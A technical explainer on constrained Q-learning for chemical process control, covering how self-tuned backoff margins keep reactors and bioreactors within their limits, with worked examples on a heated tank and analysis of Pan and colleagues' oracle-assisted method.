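# Constrained Q-learning with self-tuned constraint tightening

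## What has to be safe, when, and with what probability

Constrained Q-learning is a type of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It trains the controller to earn reward while keeping a system within limits, such as a maximum reactor temperature or battery voltage. Constraint tightening holds the controller to a somewhat stricter limit than the real one, which leaves a margin for random disturbances and errors in what the controller has learned. In self-tuned methods, an algorithm computes this margin from simulations or observed errors, so it doesn't have to be chosen by hand.

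Papers in this field use "safe" for at least four different requirements, some of them weaker than they sound. A controller that meets one of these requirements after training may have violated it thousands of times during training.

### Q-learning and exploration

At each time step, the controller reads the state s of the system (in a reactor, the temperature and the concentrations), chooses an action a (a coolant flow, a feed rate) and receives a reward r. The system then moves to a new state s′, partly at random. A policy assigns an action to every state. A run, or episode, is one pass from start to finish, such as a single batch. The best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards over a run, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks later rewards.

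Q-learning gets at that policy through the Q-function, Q(s, a): a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. With a good Q-function in hand, the controller only has to find the action with the highest value. The estimate starts out arbitrary, and the algorithm corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

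The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the learned value and a target computed from the step just observed. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. If Q(s, a) is 10, the reward is 1, the best next action has value 12 and γ is 0.9, then the target is 11.8 and the TD error is 1.8. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves to 10.18. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses costs instead of rewards, so its formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum. A table of values is enough for a small number of states and actions, but for continuous temperatures and flows a neural network replaces the table.

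Q-learning works only if the controller explores. It usually does this with an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value, with ε lowered as training goes on. The update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the controller does next, so Q-learning can learn about a good policy while following a bad one. Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-function, as Bloor and colleagues note, given sufficient exploration and a suitable schedule of learning rates. Sufficient exploration means, roughly, trying every action in every state repeatedly, including the actions that overheat the reactor.

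Kandel and Moura (2020) point out in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* that random exploration offers no direct way to stay within the limits, and that a controller that starts with no knowledge of the system can learn what is unsafe only by doing something unsafe. They call this a "chicken and egg" problem.

### Limits, and margins inside them

The standard framework for adding limits is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the set-up above, with the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier.) Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the task is to maximise the expected total reward subject to

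E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ κ

where κ is a budget. There may be several such costs, each with its own budget. Many algorithms for this problem put a price on the cost, subtract it from the reward, and raise the price for as long as the policy overspends. A cruder method fixes the price in advance. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried that on a humanoid robot learning to squat. The fixed penalty did about as well as their constrained method once they had the right weight, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way of knowing it beforehand.

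It is also possible to keep the limits out of the reward altogether. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, train one constraint function G for each limit, next to the Q-function. A constraint function is a learned estimate of how far an action will lead the system past the limit, now or later; a value at or below zero means predicted safe. At every step their controller then solves

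maximise Q(s, a) over a, subject to G(s, a) + b ≤ 0 for every limit.

The number b is the margin, which process engineers call a backoff. Kandel and Moura call theirs an offset. With b = 0, the controller may go right up to its estimate of the limit. A larger b keeps the system further from the limit, so it breaks the limit less often but earns less reward.

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. The most profitable operating point of a chemical plant often lies exactly on one or more of its limits, and a plant that runs there will cross them whenever something disturbs it. Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1994), in *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control*, used "back-off" for the distance the operating point has to move away from the limits, and measured its cost under different control schemes. In some early methods, engineers moved the operating point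 far enough to absorb the largest disturbance within a range of frequencies. Later methods described the disturbances by their variance. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, draw an ellipsoid around the operating point that contains the plant's fluctuations with a chosen probability (two standard deviations for 95%), and look for the most profitable point at which the whole ellipsoid fits inside the limits. The margin depends on how much the limited quantities vary while the controller is running, as Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti (2019) point out in *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection*, so a controller that keeps those quantities steadier lets the plant run closer to its limits.

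Margins then moved into model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a model of the system to optimise a plan at every step and carries out the plan's first action. In 2019, Bradford sampled many plausible models of a plant and computed margins from offline simulations of the controller. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) applied the technique to reinforcement learning and cited Bradford's work as one of the approaches it followed.

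Reinforcement learning appealed to chemical engineers because MPC needs an accurate model and must solve an optimisation problem while the plant is running, whereas a learned controller has done most of its computing beforehand. Pan and colleagues thought the technique had stayed out of industry mainly because it could not keep a process within limits. They did not think the constrained Markov decision process solved this problem, because its constraints hold only in expectation. Margins were a natural solution, since process engineers already knew how to compute them from simulations. For instance, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, aimed to keep a simulated batch process within both its limits in 99% of runs.

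### Four requirements that all pass for "safe"

An invented example helps distinguish the requirements. A controller heats a tank of liquid in batches. The temperature must not exceed 420 K, but hotter batches yield more product, so the reward encourages the controller to operate close to the limit. Because of disturbances, each batch's peak temperature is normally distributed around the controller's target peak, with a standard deviation of 4 K.

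In a constrained Markov decision process, a controller is "safe" if its expected cost is under a budget. Suppose the cost of a batch is the number of kelvins by which its peak temperature exceeds 420 K, and the budget is 2 K. A controller that aims for a peak of exactly 420 K breaks the limit in half of all batches, but it counts as safe because its average cost is only about 1.6 K.

A **joint chance constraint** counts bad runs instead. It is the requirement that all limits hold at all steps of a run with probability at least 1 − ω:

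P(every limit holds at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − ω

The allowed violation probability, ω, is the largest acceptable chance that a run breaks any limit. With ω = 0.01, at most one batch in a hundred may go above 420 K at any point in the run. Pan and colleagues state their problem in this form. It ignores the size of a violation, so a batch that peaks at 420.1 K counts as much as one that peaks at 470 K.

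**Zero cumulative violation** means that the shortfall against a constraint, summed over episodes, is zero. Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in this sum, so the guarantee is not necessarily stricter than either of the guarantees above. Suppose the tank has a budget of 1 K of excess per batch. One batch overshoots by 5 K, which is 4 K over budget, and the next four do not overshoot, so each is 1 K under budget. The sum is zero, although the tank has reached 425 K. Triple-Q, a later constrained Q-learning algorithm, has a theoretical guarantee of this kind.

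Finally, a requirement can limit the **long-run error rate**, so that the fraction of steps with a violation settles at or below a target over a long enough stretch of operation. Methods that adjust the margin after each observed error typically have this guarantee. A rate of 1% allows 100 violations in 10,000 steps, even if all 100 are consecutive.

### Why "on average" may mean half the time

Pan and colleagues remark that a controller that meets its limits only in expectation breaks them, loosely speaking, 50% of the time. For example, if the tank's peak temperature averages exactly the 420 K limit and the scatter around that average is symmetrical, half the batches exceed the limit.

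Keeping the mean peak temperature at the 420 K limit does not determine how often batches break it. If nine batches in ten peak at 419 K and the tenth at 429 K, the mean is 420 K and one batch in ten breaks the limit. If nine peak at 421 K and the tenth at 411 K, the mean is the same, but nine in ten break it. Long runs also have many chances to break the limit. If the temperature at each of 12 steps varied independently and symmetrically around 420 K, only about one run in 4,000 would stay below the limit throughout.

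Measurements in the same paper support this. Pan and colleagues compared their method with an MPC controller that planned with average parameter values and ignored the scatter. In a simulated bioreactor, the MPC controller broke a limit on nitrate in 12% of runs and a limit on the ratio of product to biomass in 53%. In a second simulated reactor, it broke the temperature limit, also 420 K, in 66% of runs and the volume limit in 6%. Two of the four rates are fairly close to a half. The volume hardly varied from run to run, which probably explains the 6%.

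The complaint about expectations does not apply to every constraint on an expected cost. Suppose each step outside the limits costs 1, every other step costs 0, and there is no discounting. The expected cost is then the expected number of bad steps. By Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), this number is at least the probability that a run contains any bad step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to show that a budget of ω on the expected count guarantees the joint chance constraint at level ω. Mestres and colleagues extend the argument to discounted costs, with a small error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The protection an expectation constraint gives therefore depends on the choice of cost and budget. With a budget of one bad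 step per run, a controller could break the limit once in every run and still satisfy the constraint.

The strict budget leads to excess caution. A reactor that overheats at the first of 12 steps and stays hot counts as 12 violations. If that happens in 1% of runs and the other runs have no violations, the joint chance constraint holds at ω = 0.01, yet the expected count is 0.12, twelve times the budget. Mestres and colleagues conclude that the two formulations are not equivalent, but they trained their robots on a smoothed version of the count because learning tended to stall on the chance constraint itself. It may have stalled because a single yes or no per run gives the learner little information.

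Averaging over the steps of a run loses information too. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the average, over its steps, of the probability of being safe at that step. Paternain and colleagues note that meeting the target on this average is necessary but not sufficient for meeting it over whole runs. With 12 steps and a target of 0.99, a reactor that is always safe at eleven steps and overheats at the other in 12% of runs meets the average exactly, although only 88% of its runs are safe. They therefore tighten the averaged constraint by a suitable amount, which is again a margin.

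### Adding up limits and steps

Pan and colleagues' bioreactor test has two limits and 12 steps, so each run has 24 conditions to meet. If each condition holds with probability 0.99 and they are independent, all 24 hold with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79, so roughly one run in five violates at least one.

Real conditions are seldom independent, since a tank that is too hot at one step tends to be too hot at the next. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one failure is at most 24 × 0.01 = 0.24, so all the conditions hold with probability at least 0.76, however they depend on one another. That probability can be as high as 0.99 if the failures all occur in the same few runs.

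The overlap between failures varies even within one paper. Without a margin, Pan and colleagues' learned controller broke one bioreactor limit in 77% of runs, the other in 24%, and at least one in 82%, which is about what we would expect if the two failures were independent. In their second reactor, the rates were 41% and 3%, and at least one limit was broken in 44% of runs, so the two kinds of failure apparently hardly ever happened together.

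A designer who wants all 24 conditions to hold for the whole run with probability 0.99, and doesn't know how much their violations overlap, has to use Boole's inequality and make each condition hold with probability of about 0.9996. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) also splits the joint constraint into individual ones and tightens each of them. Splitting the constraint this way is safe but usually more cautious than necessary.

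A probability constraint called "joint" may not cover the whole run. Bloor and colleagues use the word for separate constraints that each cover all the limits at one time step. If twelve such constraints each hold with probability 0.99, the probability of meeting every limit over all twelve steps is only guaranteed to be at least 0.88.

### The finished policy and the policies before it

All of these probabilities can describe one fixed policy, but learning produces a new policy after every update and adds random exploratory actions. Bloor and colleagues therefore classify safety claims by whether a limit holds in expectation or at every step, and by whether the claim covers training or only deployment. They write that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step in both phases, while standard constrained methods mostly offer limits that hold in expectation for the converged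 policy.

Wachi and colleagues survey more than forty algorithms and mark whether each guarantees safety during training, after convergence, both or neither. Constrained policy optimization, one of the best known, has neither guarantee. Algorithms that limit cumulative cost usually aim for safety after convergence and only encourage it during training. Most guarantees that hold during training are for limits that apply at each step.

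Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers the whole of training. Their method moves the policy in small steps, each chosen to preserve the constraint. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the constraint by more than a fixed amount. This amount is the bias in the method's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. A designer could remove the excess by tightening the constraint by the same amount, but Mestres and colleagues have no tight figure for their estimators' bias. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on step size and number of runs, so the theorem does not account for their experimental finding that their robots broke the limits far less often in training than robots without constraints did.

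Even if a guarantee held exactly for every policy, individual episodes could still violate the constraints. Suppose each policy used in training meets a joint chance constraint with ω = 0.02 and runs exactly at that level of risk, and training takes 25 episodes on the real system. If episodes fail independently, the chance of completing all 25 without a violation is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one violation, even though every policy counts as safe. Training can also take far more than 25 episodes. For the bioreactor, Pan and colleagues used 2,000 rounds of 100 episodes each. At a risk of just 1% per episode, those 200,000 episodes would produce roughly 2,000 violations.

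### The simulator and the plant

Pan and colleagues avoid that problem by training first on a simulator, the computer model of the process, and then moving to the plant, the real system. Doing all the training on the plant would be impractical, because a bioreactor batch lasts 240 hours and 200,000 of them in sequence would take about 5,500 years. Training also begins with ε = 0.99, which makes almost every early action random. That would be too dangerous on a reactor that can run away thermally, whereas on a simulator it only wastes some computing time.

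"Safe during training" can therefore mean only that the plant was not used in training. Wachi and colleagues similarly observe that offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, poses no risk while it learns because the learner never interacts with the real system. Training away from the plant is a good way to avoid accidents if there is enough data or an accurate simulator, but it is a different achievement from exploring a live process without breaking its limits.

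It also makes safety depend on how well the simulator matches the plant. Suppose the tank's designers assume a standard deviation of 4 K and have the controller aim for 412 K, which is 8 K below the 420 K limit. In the simulator, 2.3% of batches exceed the limit. If the real standard deviation is 6 K, the same controller exceeds it in about 9% of batches. If the standard deviation is right but the real tank runs 4 K hotter than the model, the figure is 16%. No number of additional simulated runs would have revealed either error.

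Pan and colleagues' violation rates all come from simulations with an assumed spread of parameters, so they apply only to a plant whose uncertainty matches that assumption. Mestres and colleagues also ran their policies on a real humanoid and a real drone with no further training. To prepare the policies for this transfer, they randomly varied the friction, disturbances and sensor errors in simulation. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, which shows that a transfer can work. However, the violation rates in the paper's training curves come from simulation, and a handful of successful flights cannot confirm a small ω.

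In the workflow that Pan and colleagues propose, the controller keeps learning after it is transferred from the simulator to the plant, because the two differ. Each update produces a new policy, but the violation rate was measured on the simulator for an earlier one.

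## Learning what an action will earn and which limits it will break

Pan and colleagues run an algorithm called oracle-assisted constrained Q-learning on the simulator. It trains one neural network to predict reward and a separate network for each limit, and combines their predictions only when the controller has to choose an action.

In their bioreactor example, cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The controller sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow every 20 hours, twelve times per batch. The nitrate concentration must not exceed 800 mg/L, and phycocyanin must not exceed 11 mg per gram of biomass. The reward is the phycocyanin concentration at the end of the batch.

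### From simulated batches to training data

Each iteration of training begins with 100 simulated batches. The simulator draws new starting concentrations and new values of three uncertain model parameters for every batch, so the same actions give somewhat different results each time. At each step the controller takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action its networks rate best. The algorithm records each batch's states, actions and rewards.

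Once a run has finished, the algorithm works out what the networks should have predicted. For the Q-network, this is a Q-value for each step. Pan and colleagues define Q-values with the usual formula, which contains the best next action, but they extract them from finished runs. This suggests that the target is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.

For each limit, the target is the **oracle value**, the worst constraint value reached from the current step to the end of the run:

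ĝₜ = max gₜ′ over all t′ ≥ t

Here g is the distance past the limit. With a nitrate limit of 800 mg/L, a concentration of 750 mg/L gives g = −50, and 830 mg/L gives g = +30. The oracle value depends on the rest of the run, so nobody can know it when the action is taken, but a simulator can finish the run and then calculate it.

The heated tank from the previous section, with its limit of 420 K, shows how the two targets differ. Suppose a batch has three steps and there is no discounting:

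| Step | Temperature | g | Reward | Reward target | Oracle value | Sum of g from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 K | −10 | 2 | 10 | +4 | −11 |
| 2 | 424 K | +4 | 3 | 8 | +4 | −1 |
| 3 | 415 K | −5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

The reward target adds up the rewards still to come, while the oracle value is the largest constraint value still to come. For example, at step 1 the tank is 10 K below its 420 K limit, but the action taken there gets an oracle value of +4 because the tank later reaches 424 K.

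The algorithm stores these results in replay buffers of past data points. It trains on random samples from them because consecutive steps of one run are too alike to be good training data on their own. One buffer holds up to 3,000 state-action pairs with their reward targets, and each limit has a separate buffer of 30,000 points for its oracle values. At the end of each iteration, the algorithm samples 100 points for the Q-network and 500 and 1,000 for the two constraint networks, then adjusts each network's weights slightly to bring its predictions closer to the targets.

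As written, the algorithm adjusts each network once per iteration, or 2,000 times during training. This isn't many for a neural network, and the predictions may well contain sizeable errors when training ends.

### Why the worst value and not the sum

Pan and colleagues explain the oracle value with a car that has to get close to a wall as fast as possible without hitting it. The car can accelerate for some time without breaking any limit. At some point it is going too fast to avoid a crash, although it hasn't touched anything yet. A constraint function that looked only one step ahead would stay negative until it was too late to brake.

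This is a good argument for looking ahead, but it doesn't show that the maximum is better than a sum of future violations, which also looks ahead. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object that cumulative costs spread the danger of one moment over the whole run. A car has to keep its distance all the time, and a collision may take a single time step. The last column of the table has this problem. The sum of g is negative at every step, so a network trained on it would rate all three actions as safe, including the one that led to 424 K.

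If the sum counted only the steps above the limit, it would be zero exactly when the run has no violation, and in a system without randomness it would give the same safe actions as the maximum. But every safe action would have the value zero, whether it kept the tank 1 K or 50 K below the limit. A margin would then be unusable, because G + b would be positive for every action with any b above zero. The oracle value still shows how far below the limit the temperature stays, and it is in the same units as the limit. A margin of 8 K therefore means that the predicted worst temperature may not exceed 412 K.

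The sum also doesn't distinguish how far a run exceeds the limit from how long it stays there. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one large violation can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small.

The maximum doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. In the table, the tank is already at 424 K when the controller chooses its second action. The oracle value of that action is +4 whether the controller cools the tank at once or leaves it at 424 K for the rest of the batch, so the constraint function gives the controller no reason to return quickly within the limits. The joint chance constraint doesn't either, since it already counts the run as a failure. This seems to be a weakness for a reactor in which a long overheating is worse than a short one.

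Limiting the peak also has a mathematical drawback. When the constraints are on expected sums, an algorithm can find the best permitted policy by adjusting a penalty for violations, under mild conditions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that this can fail for a limit on the peak, even in a system with two states. Pan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by applying the limits directly to each action instead of adjusting such a penalty, but this doesn't prove that their policy is the best permitted one.

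The oracle value also follows a recursion in which it equals the larger of the present g and the oracle value at the next step. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the use of this recursion in learning to Akametalu, Fisac and others in 2018 and 2019. Yu and colleagues use it to update their estimate from one step to the next, much as Q-learning does. Pan and colleagues instead wait for the run to finish, which requires complete runs but keeps the errors of one prediction out of the next target.

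### Choosing an action

The controller now has to find the action with the largest Q(s, a) among those with G(s, a) + b ≤ 0 for every limit. Light and inflow can take any value within a range, and the networks' predictions can have many local peaks over that range, so there is no formula for the answer. Pan and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which scores a set of candidate actions, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. The score is

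f(a) = Q(s, a) + Σ Cⱼ min(0, −(Gⱼ(s, a) + bⱼ))

where j runs over the limits. If an action meets all the tightened limits, the second term is zero and the score is just the predicted reward. Otherwise the score falls by Cⱼ for every unit of predicted excess. Suppose C is 100. An action with a Q-value of 0.170 and a predicted excess of 2 mg/L scores about −200, and loses to a perfectly safe one with a Q-value of 0.150.

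These penalties are easier to set than penalties in the reward, since C only has to be large. They are also not part of the reward targets, so an engineer can change the margin later without retraining the networks. However, they do not forbid any action, so if every candidate has a predicted excess, the search still returns one, usually the one with the smallest weighted excess, and the controller carries it out.

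An evolutionary search may also miss the best action. Bloor and colleagues describe later work by Burtea and Tsay, who choose the action by solving a constrained optimisation problem directly over the Q-network, with constraints that are known in advance rather than learned. A better solver would help less here, because any errors in the learned constraint networks would remain.

### Why a margin of zero fails

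With b = 0, the trained controller broke at least one of the bioreactor's limits in 82% of runs, although it chose actions that its networks rated safe.

This is partly because the oracle value is random. The same action in the same state leads to a different worst value in each run, but the network predicts a single number. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 out of 100 runs have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. A network that minimised its squared error on these outcomes would predict the mean, 10.

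The prediction could be even lower if Pan and colleagues trained the constraint networks with the Huber loss, as they did the Q-network. This loss gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. With the usual threshold of 1, the best single prediction for Tetteh and Fleming's example would be about 0.1. Errors in the nitrate concentration can easily be tens of mg/L, so unless the data were rescaled, the network would predict values close to the median. If an action's median worst value is exactly on the limit, the action breaks the limit in half of all runs.

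The controller also repeats this choice at every step. If nitrate is by chance lower than expected so far in a batch, the next action may bring the predicted worst value back up to the limit. Each batch therefore has several chances to exceed the limit, which may be one reason why 77% of runs broke it rather than about 50%.

Old data add another error, because an oracle value depends on everything the controller did in the rest of the run and so reflects the policy at that time. An iteration produces about 1,200 data points, so a constraint buffer of 30,000 covers roughly the last 25 iterations if it discards the oldest points first. Early in training, the policy changes a good deal over that span. The error can go in either direction. Random actions later in a run may make an earlier action look worse than it is, while a newer policy that operates closer to the limit may make an action more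 dangerous than the old data suggest. By the end of training, the policy has probably settled down, so this error should matter less than the others.

The search tends to select actions whose danger the network underestimates. Suppose 20 candidate actions would each take the tank 5 K past its limit, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 K. Each action has about an 11% chance of being wrongly predicted to stay within the limit, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is 89%. If the misjudged actions also have the highest predicted rewards, the controller will choose one of them. The effect is weaker in a real network, whose errors are not independent because similar actions get similar predictions, but a longer search still has more opportunities to find an action whose danger is underestimated.

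In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues measured this kind of bias in two other constrained methods. During training, the predicted costs were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. In methods like Q-learning, part of this bias comes from targets that contain a minimum over noisy predictions. Pan and colleagues' targets contain no such minimum, so errors don't build up from one target to the next, but their method still uses noisy predictions to select actions.

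A search over a learned function can choose a very bad action where there are few data. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, trained a model of future reward on the records of 95 start-ups of a simulated polymerisation reactor, then let a controller choose the action with the highest prediction. The coolant temperature in the records stayed between 340 and 345 K. In 13 of 15 runs, the controller set it to 400 K, the highest value available, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. When Chan and colleagues subtracted three standard deviations of the model's uncertainty from each prediction, none of the 15 runs failed.

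Their result concerns predicted reward, not a constraint network, and their controller received no data on the consequences of its mistakes. Pan and colleagues' learner receives this data during training. If it tries an action that the network wrongly predicts is safe, the simulated batch breaks a limit, the oracle value for that violation goes into the buffer, and later predictions improve. But this correction requires a violation, and it stops when training ends.

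A margin compensates for all these errors together. Alternatively, the network could learn a different quantity. Ganai and colleagues note that, in a random system, the recursion for the worst value gives only an expected maximum, which is of little use for a hard limit. Replacing g with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise makes the learned value the probability of a violation in the rest of the run, which a designer could compare directly with ω. But a 0 doesn't show how close the run came to the limit, so small probabilities would take many runs to learn.

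### What happens during training

Training on the bioreactor starts with ε = 0.99 and margins of −500 for nitrate and −0.05 for the product limit. Negative margins loosen the limits. The nitrate margin lets the controller choose actions with a predicted nitrate concentration of up to 1,300 mg/L. The product margin lets it exceed the product limit by 0.05, about 30% of the finished controller's final product concentration.

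After each iteration, the algorithm multiplies ε by 0.99 and the margins by 0.995, according to Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, in *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a shorter version of the same work. The rest of the schedule follows from these numbers:

| Iterations completed | Random actions | Nitrate margin | Highest predicted nitrate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −500 mg/L | 1,300 mg/L |
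| 100 | 36% | −303 mg/L | 1,103 mg/L |
| 500 | 0.7% | −41 mg/L | 841 mg/L |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | −3 mg/L | 803 mg/L |
| 2,000 | practically none | −0.02 mg/L | 800 mg/L |

During training, the margins are never positive, so the limits the learner uses are never stricter than the real ones. The margin schedule is also fixed in advance, so it doesn't respond to violations. The self-tuning begins only after the last iteration.

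Training starts with loose limits because the constraint network needs data from both sides of a limit to learn where it lies. The network's weights are random at first, so a controller that strictly followed its predictions might avoid good actions and never collect the data to correct the mistake. Instead, the controller tries a wide range of actions first and concentrates on the permitted ones later.

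Learning this way causes a very large number of violations. At full inflow, 20 hours of feed add 800 mg/L of nitrate before the organisms take any up, so a single random action can supply as much nitrate as the limit allows in total. But most of the risk comes from the other 95% or so of training actions, which follow the networks' predictions under limits that are too loose or, towards the end, have no margin at all.

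Pan and colleagues report violation rates only for finished controllers, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the training runs. In the last iterations the margins are practically zero and the learner takes almost no random actions, so it behaves like the finished controller without a margin, which broke a limit in 82% of runs. If the rate was similar throughout training, about 160,000 of the 200,000 training batches broke at least one limit. The true number could be well above or below this, but the rate is certainly far above the 1% that Pan and colleagues aim for in the finished controller.

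The algorithm therefore offers no protection while it learns. The promised safety applies only to the finished policy, after a separate procedure has set its margin.

### From the simulator to the plant

Pan and colleagues would not consider this a defect, because early training takes place only on a simulator, built from physical principles or fitted to data. They also suggest starting from a policy that imitates an existing controller. Spoiling 160,000 batches in a simulator does no harm, and the constraint networks learn from those batches.

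This is a good reply for a process that has a good simulator. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) agrees that partly trained controllers should not run on a production plant, for both safety and economic reasons. But it adds that accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, and that most processes will not have one. It recommends training on historical plant data instead. Pan and colleagues' method would be difficult to use with such data, because records of normal operation may contain few of the violations needed to train its constraint networks.

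The replay buffers should help when the controller continues to learn on the plant, because they let it reuse old data. However, Pan and colleagues ran both of their case studies entirely in simulation, and their algorithm doesn't specify how much the controller should explore on the plant or which margin it should use while its networks change. In discussing another method, they write that exploratory decisions on a live process carry a high operational risk.

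Even if ε were only 0.01 on the plant, about 11% of bioreactor batches would contain at least one random action. Learning would also be slow. A batch lasts ten days and yields 12 data points, so refilling the 3,000-point reward buffer with plant data would take 250 batches, or almost seven years on one reactor. Until then, the networks would still be learning partly from the simulator, including its mistakes.

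A controller can learn on a real process under milder conditions. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller by Gil and others for the acidity of open photobioreactors. It first learned from the records of a conventional controller, then was adjusted daily while it ran the real system. Because it started from behaviour that already worked, it did not need to try random actions to find the limits.

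## Setting the margin after training

Pan and colleagues train a Q-network, plus one constraint network for each limit, but the resulting controller breaks at least one limit in most of its bioreactor runs. They then freeze the networks and search for a margin that reduces the violations. Testing each new margin requires new simulations but no new training.

To test a margin b, they run the controller S times on the simulator and count the runs that stay within the limit. That share estimates F(b), the probability that a run stays within the limit when the controller uses margin b. They want the margin at which

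F(b) = 1 − ω

For the bioreactor, S is 1,000 and ω is 0.01, so the target is 990 good runs out of 1,000. Each limit has one margin for all twelve steps. F(b) normally rises with b, and the smallest margin that reaches the target loses the least reward.

Requiring F(b) to equal 1 − ω can make the margin b negative. In Pan and colleagues' second reactor, where ω is 0.1, the controller without a margin already kept the volume within its limit in 97% of runs. Solving F(b) = 0.9 for that limit would give a negative margin, which would let the controller exceed the real limit in 10% of runs. They evidently didn't do this, since their finished controller never broke the volume limit in testing. It is safer to find the smallest nonnegative b for which F(b) ≥ 1 − ω.

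### The secant rule on the heated tank

There is no formula for F(b) or its slope, and every value costs another 1,000 simulated runs. The secant rule gets by with the last two values. It draws a straight line through them and takes the margin at which the line reaches the target:

b₃ = b₂ + (1 − ω − F(b₂)) × (b₂ − b₁) / (F(b₂) − F(b₁))

In the heated tank, with its standard deviation of 4 K, a margin of b means aiming for a peak of 420 − b. For ω = 0.01, the exact answer is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 9.3 K. Suppose the search doesn't know this and starts with margins of 0 and 4 K. With no margin, half the batches stay within the limit, and with 4 K, 84.1% do. That is a gain of about 8.5 percentage points per kelvin. Another 14.9 points are missing, so the rule adds 14.9/8.5, or about 1.7 K, and tries 5.7 K. Continuing in the same way, with exact values of F(b) and no sampling noise,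 gives:

| Margin tried | Batches within the limit | Batches over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 K | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 5.74 K | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 7.12 K | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 8.12 K | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 8.80 K | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 9.16 K | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 9.29 K | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Every margin in the table is too small. The first kelvins of margin prevent many violations and later ones prevent fewer, so the curve of F(b) flattens as it rises. A straight line through two points on the lower part of the curve doesn't flatten, so it reaches 99% at a smaller margin than the curve does, and stopping early always leaves too little margin here. A designer who stopped after two steps and accepted 7.1 K would have almost four times the allowed number of violations.

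The search also produces over 800 overheated batches in reaching 9.29 K, if each row stands for 1,000 runs. Like the training, the search has to be run on a simulator.

Starting with a larger margin doesn't reliably help. With starting margins of 4 K and 12 K, the rule first gives 11.6 K, which is safe but too cautious. The next step uses a line through the points at 11.6 K and 12 K, where the curve is almost flat, and gives a margin of 5.4 K, at which about 9% of batches overheat.

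Bisection avoids these jumps. It keeps one margin that is too small and one that is large enough, and tests the midpoint. Starting from 0 and 16 K, it tests 8, 12, 10, 9 and 9.5 K, which narrows the answer to between 9 and 9.5 K. If the search has to stop there, the designer can use 9.5 K. The secant rule is faster close to the answer, but for a safety margin I expect most engineers would prefer a search that can stop early and still give a large enough margin.

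### Sampling noise and perfect scores

In practice, the search can only estimate F(b). At the right margin, 1,000 runs contain ten violations on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Near 9.3 K, adding another kelvin of margin prevents six or seven violations per 1,000 runs, so the noise alone shifts the estimated margin by about half a kelvin.

Noise affects the estimated slope more than the estimated level. Between margins of 8.80 and 9.16 K, the true difference is about three violations per 1,000 runs, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about five. Roughly one time in four, the larger margin will appear to cause more violations than the smaller one. If the counts are 14 at 8.80 K and 15 at 9.16 K, the estimated slope is positive, so the secant rule reduces the margin to below 7.5 K, where more than 3% of batches overheat.

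Using the same 1,000 sets of random disturbances for every margin removes most of this problem. In the tank, each batch then shifts down as the margin grows, so a larger margin can never lead to more violations. The chosen margin still depends on which 1,000 sets the simulator drew.

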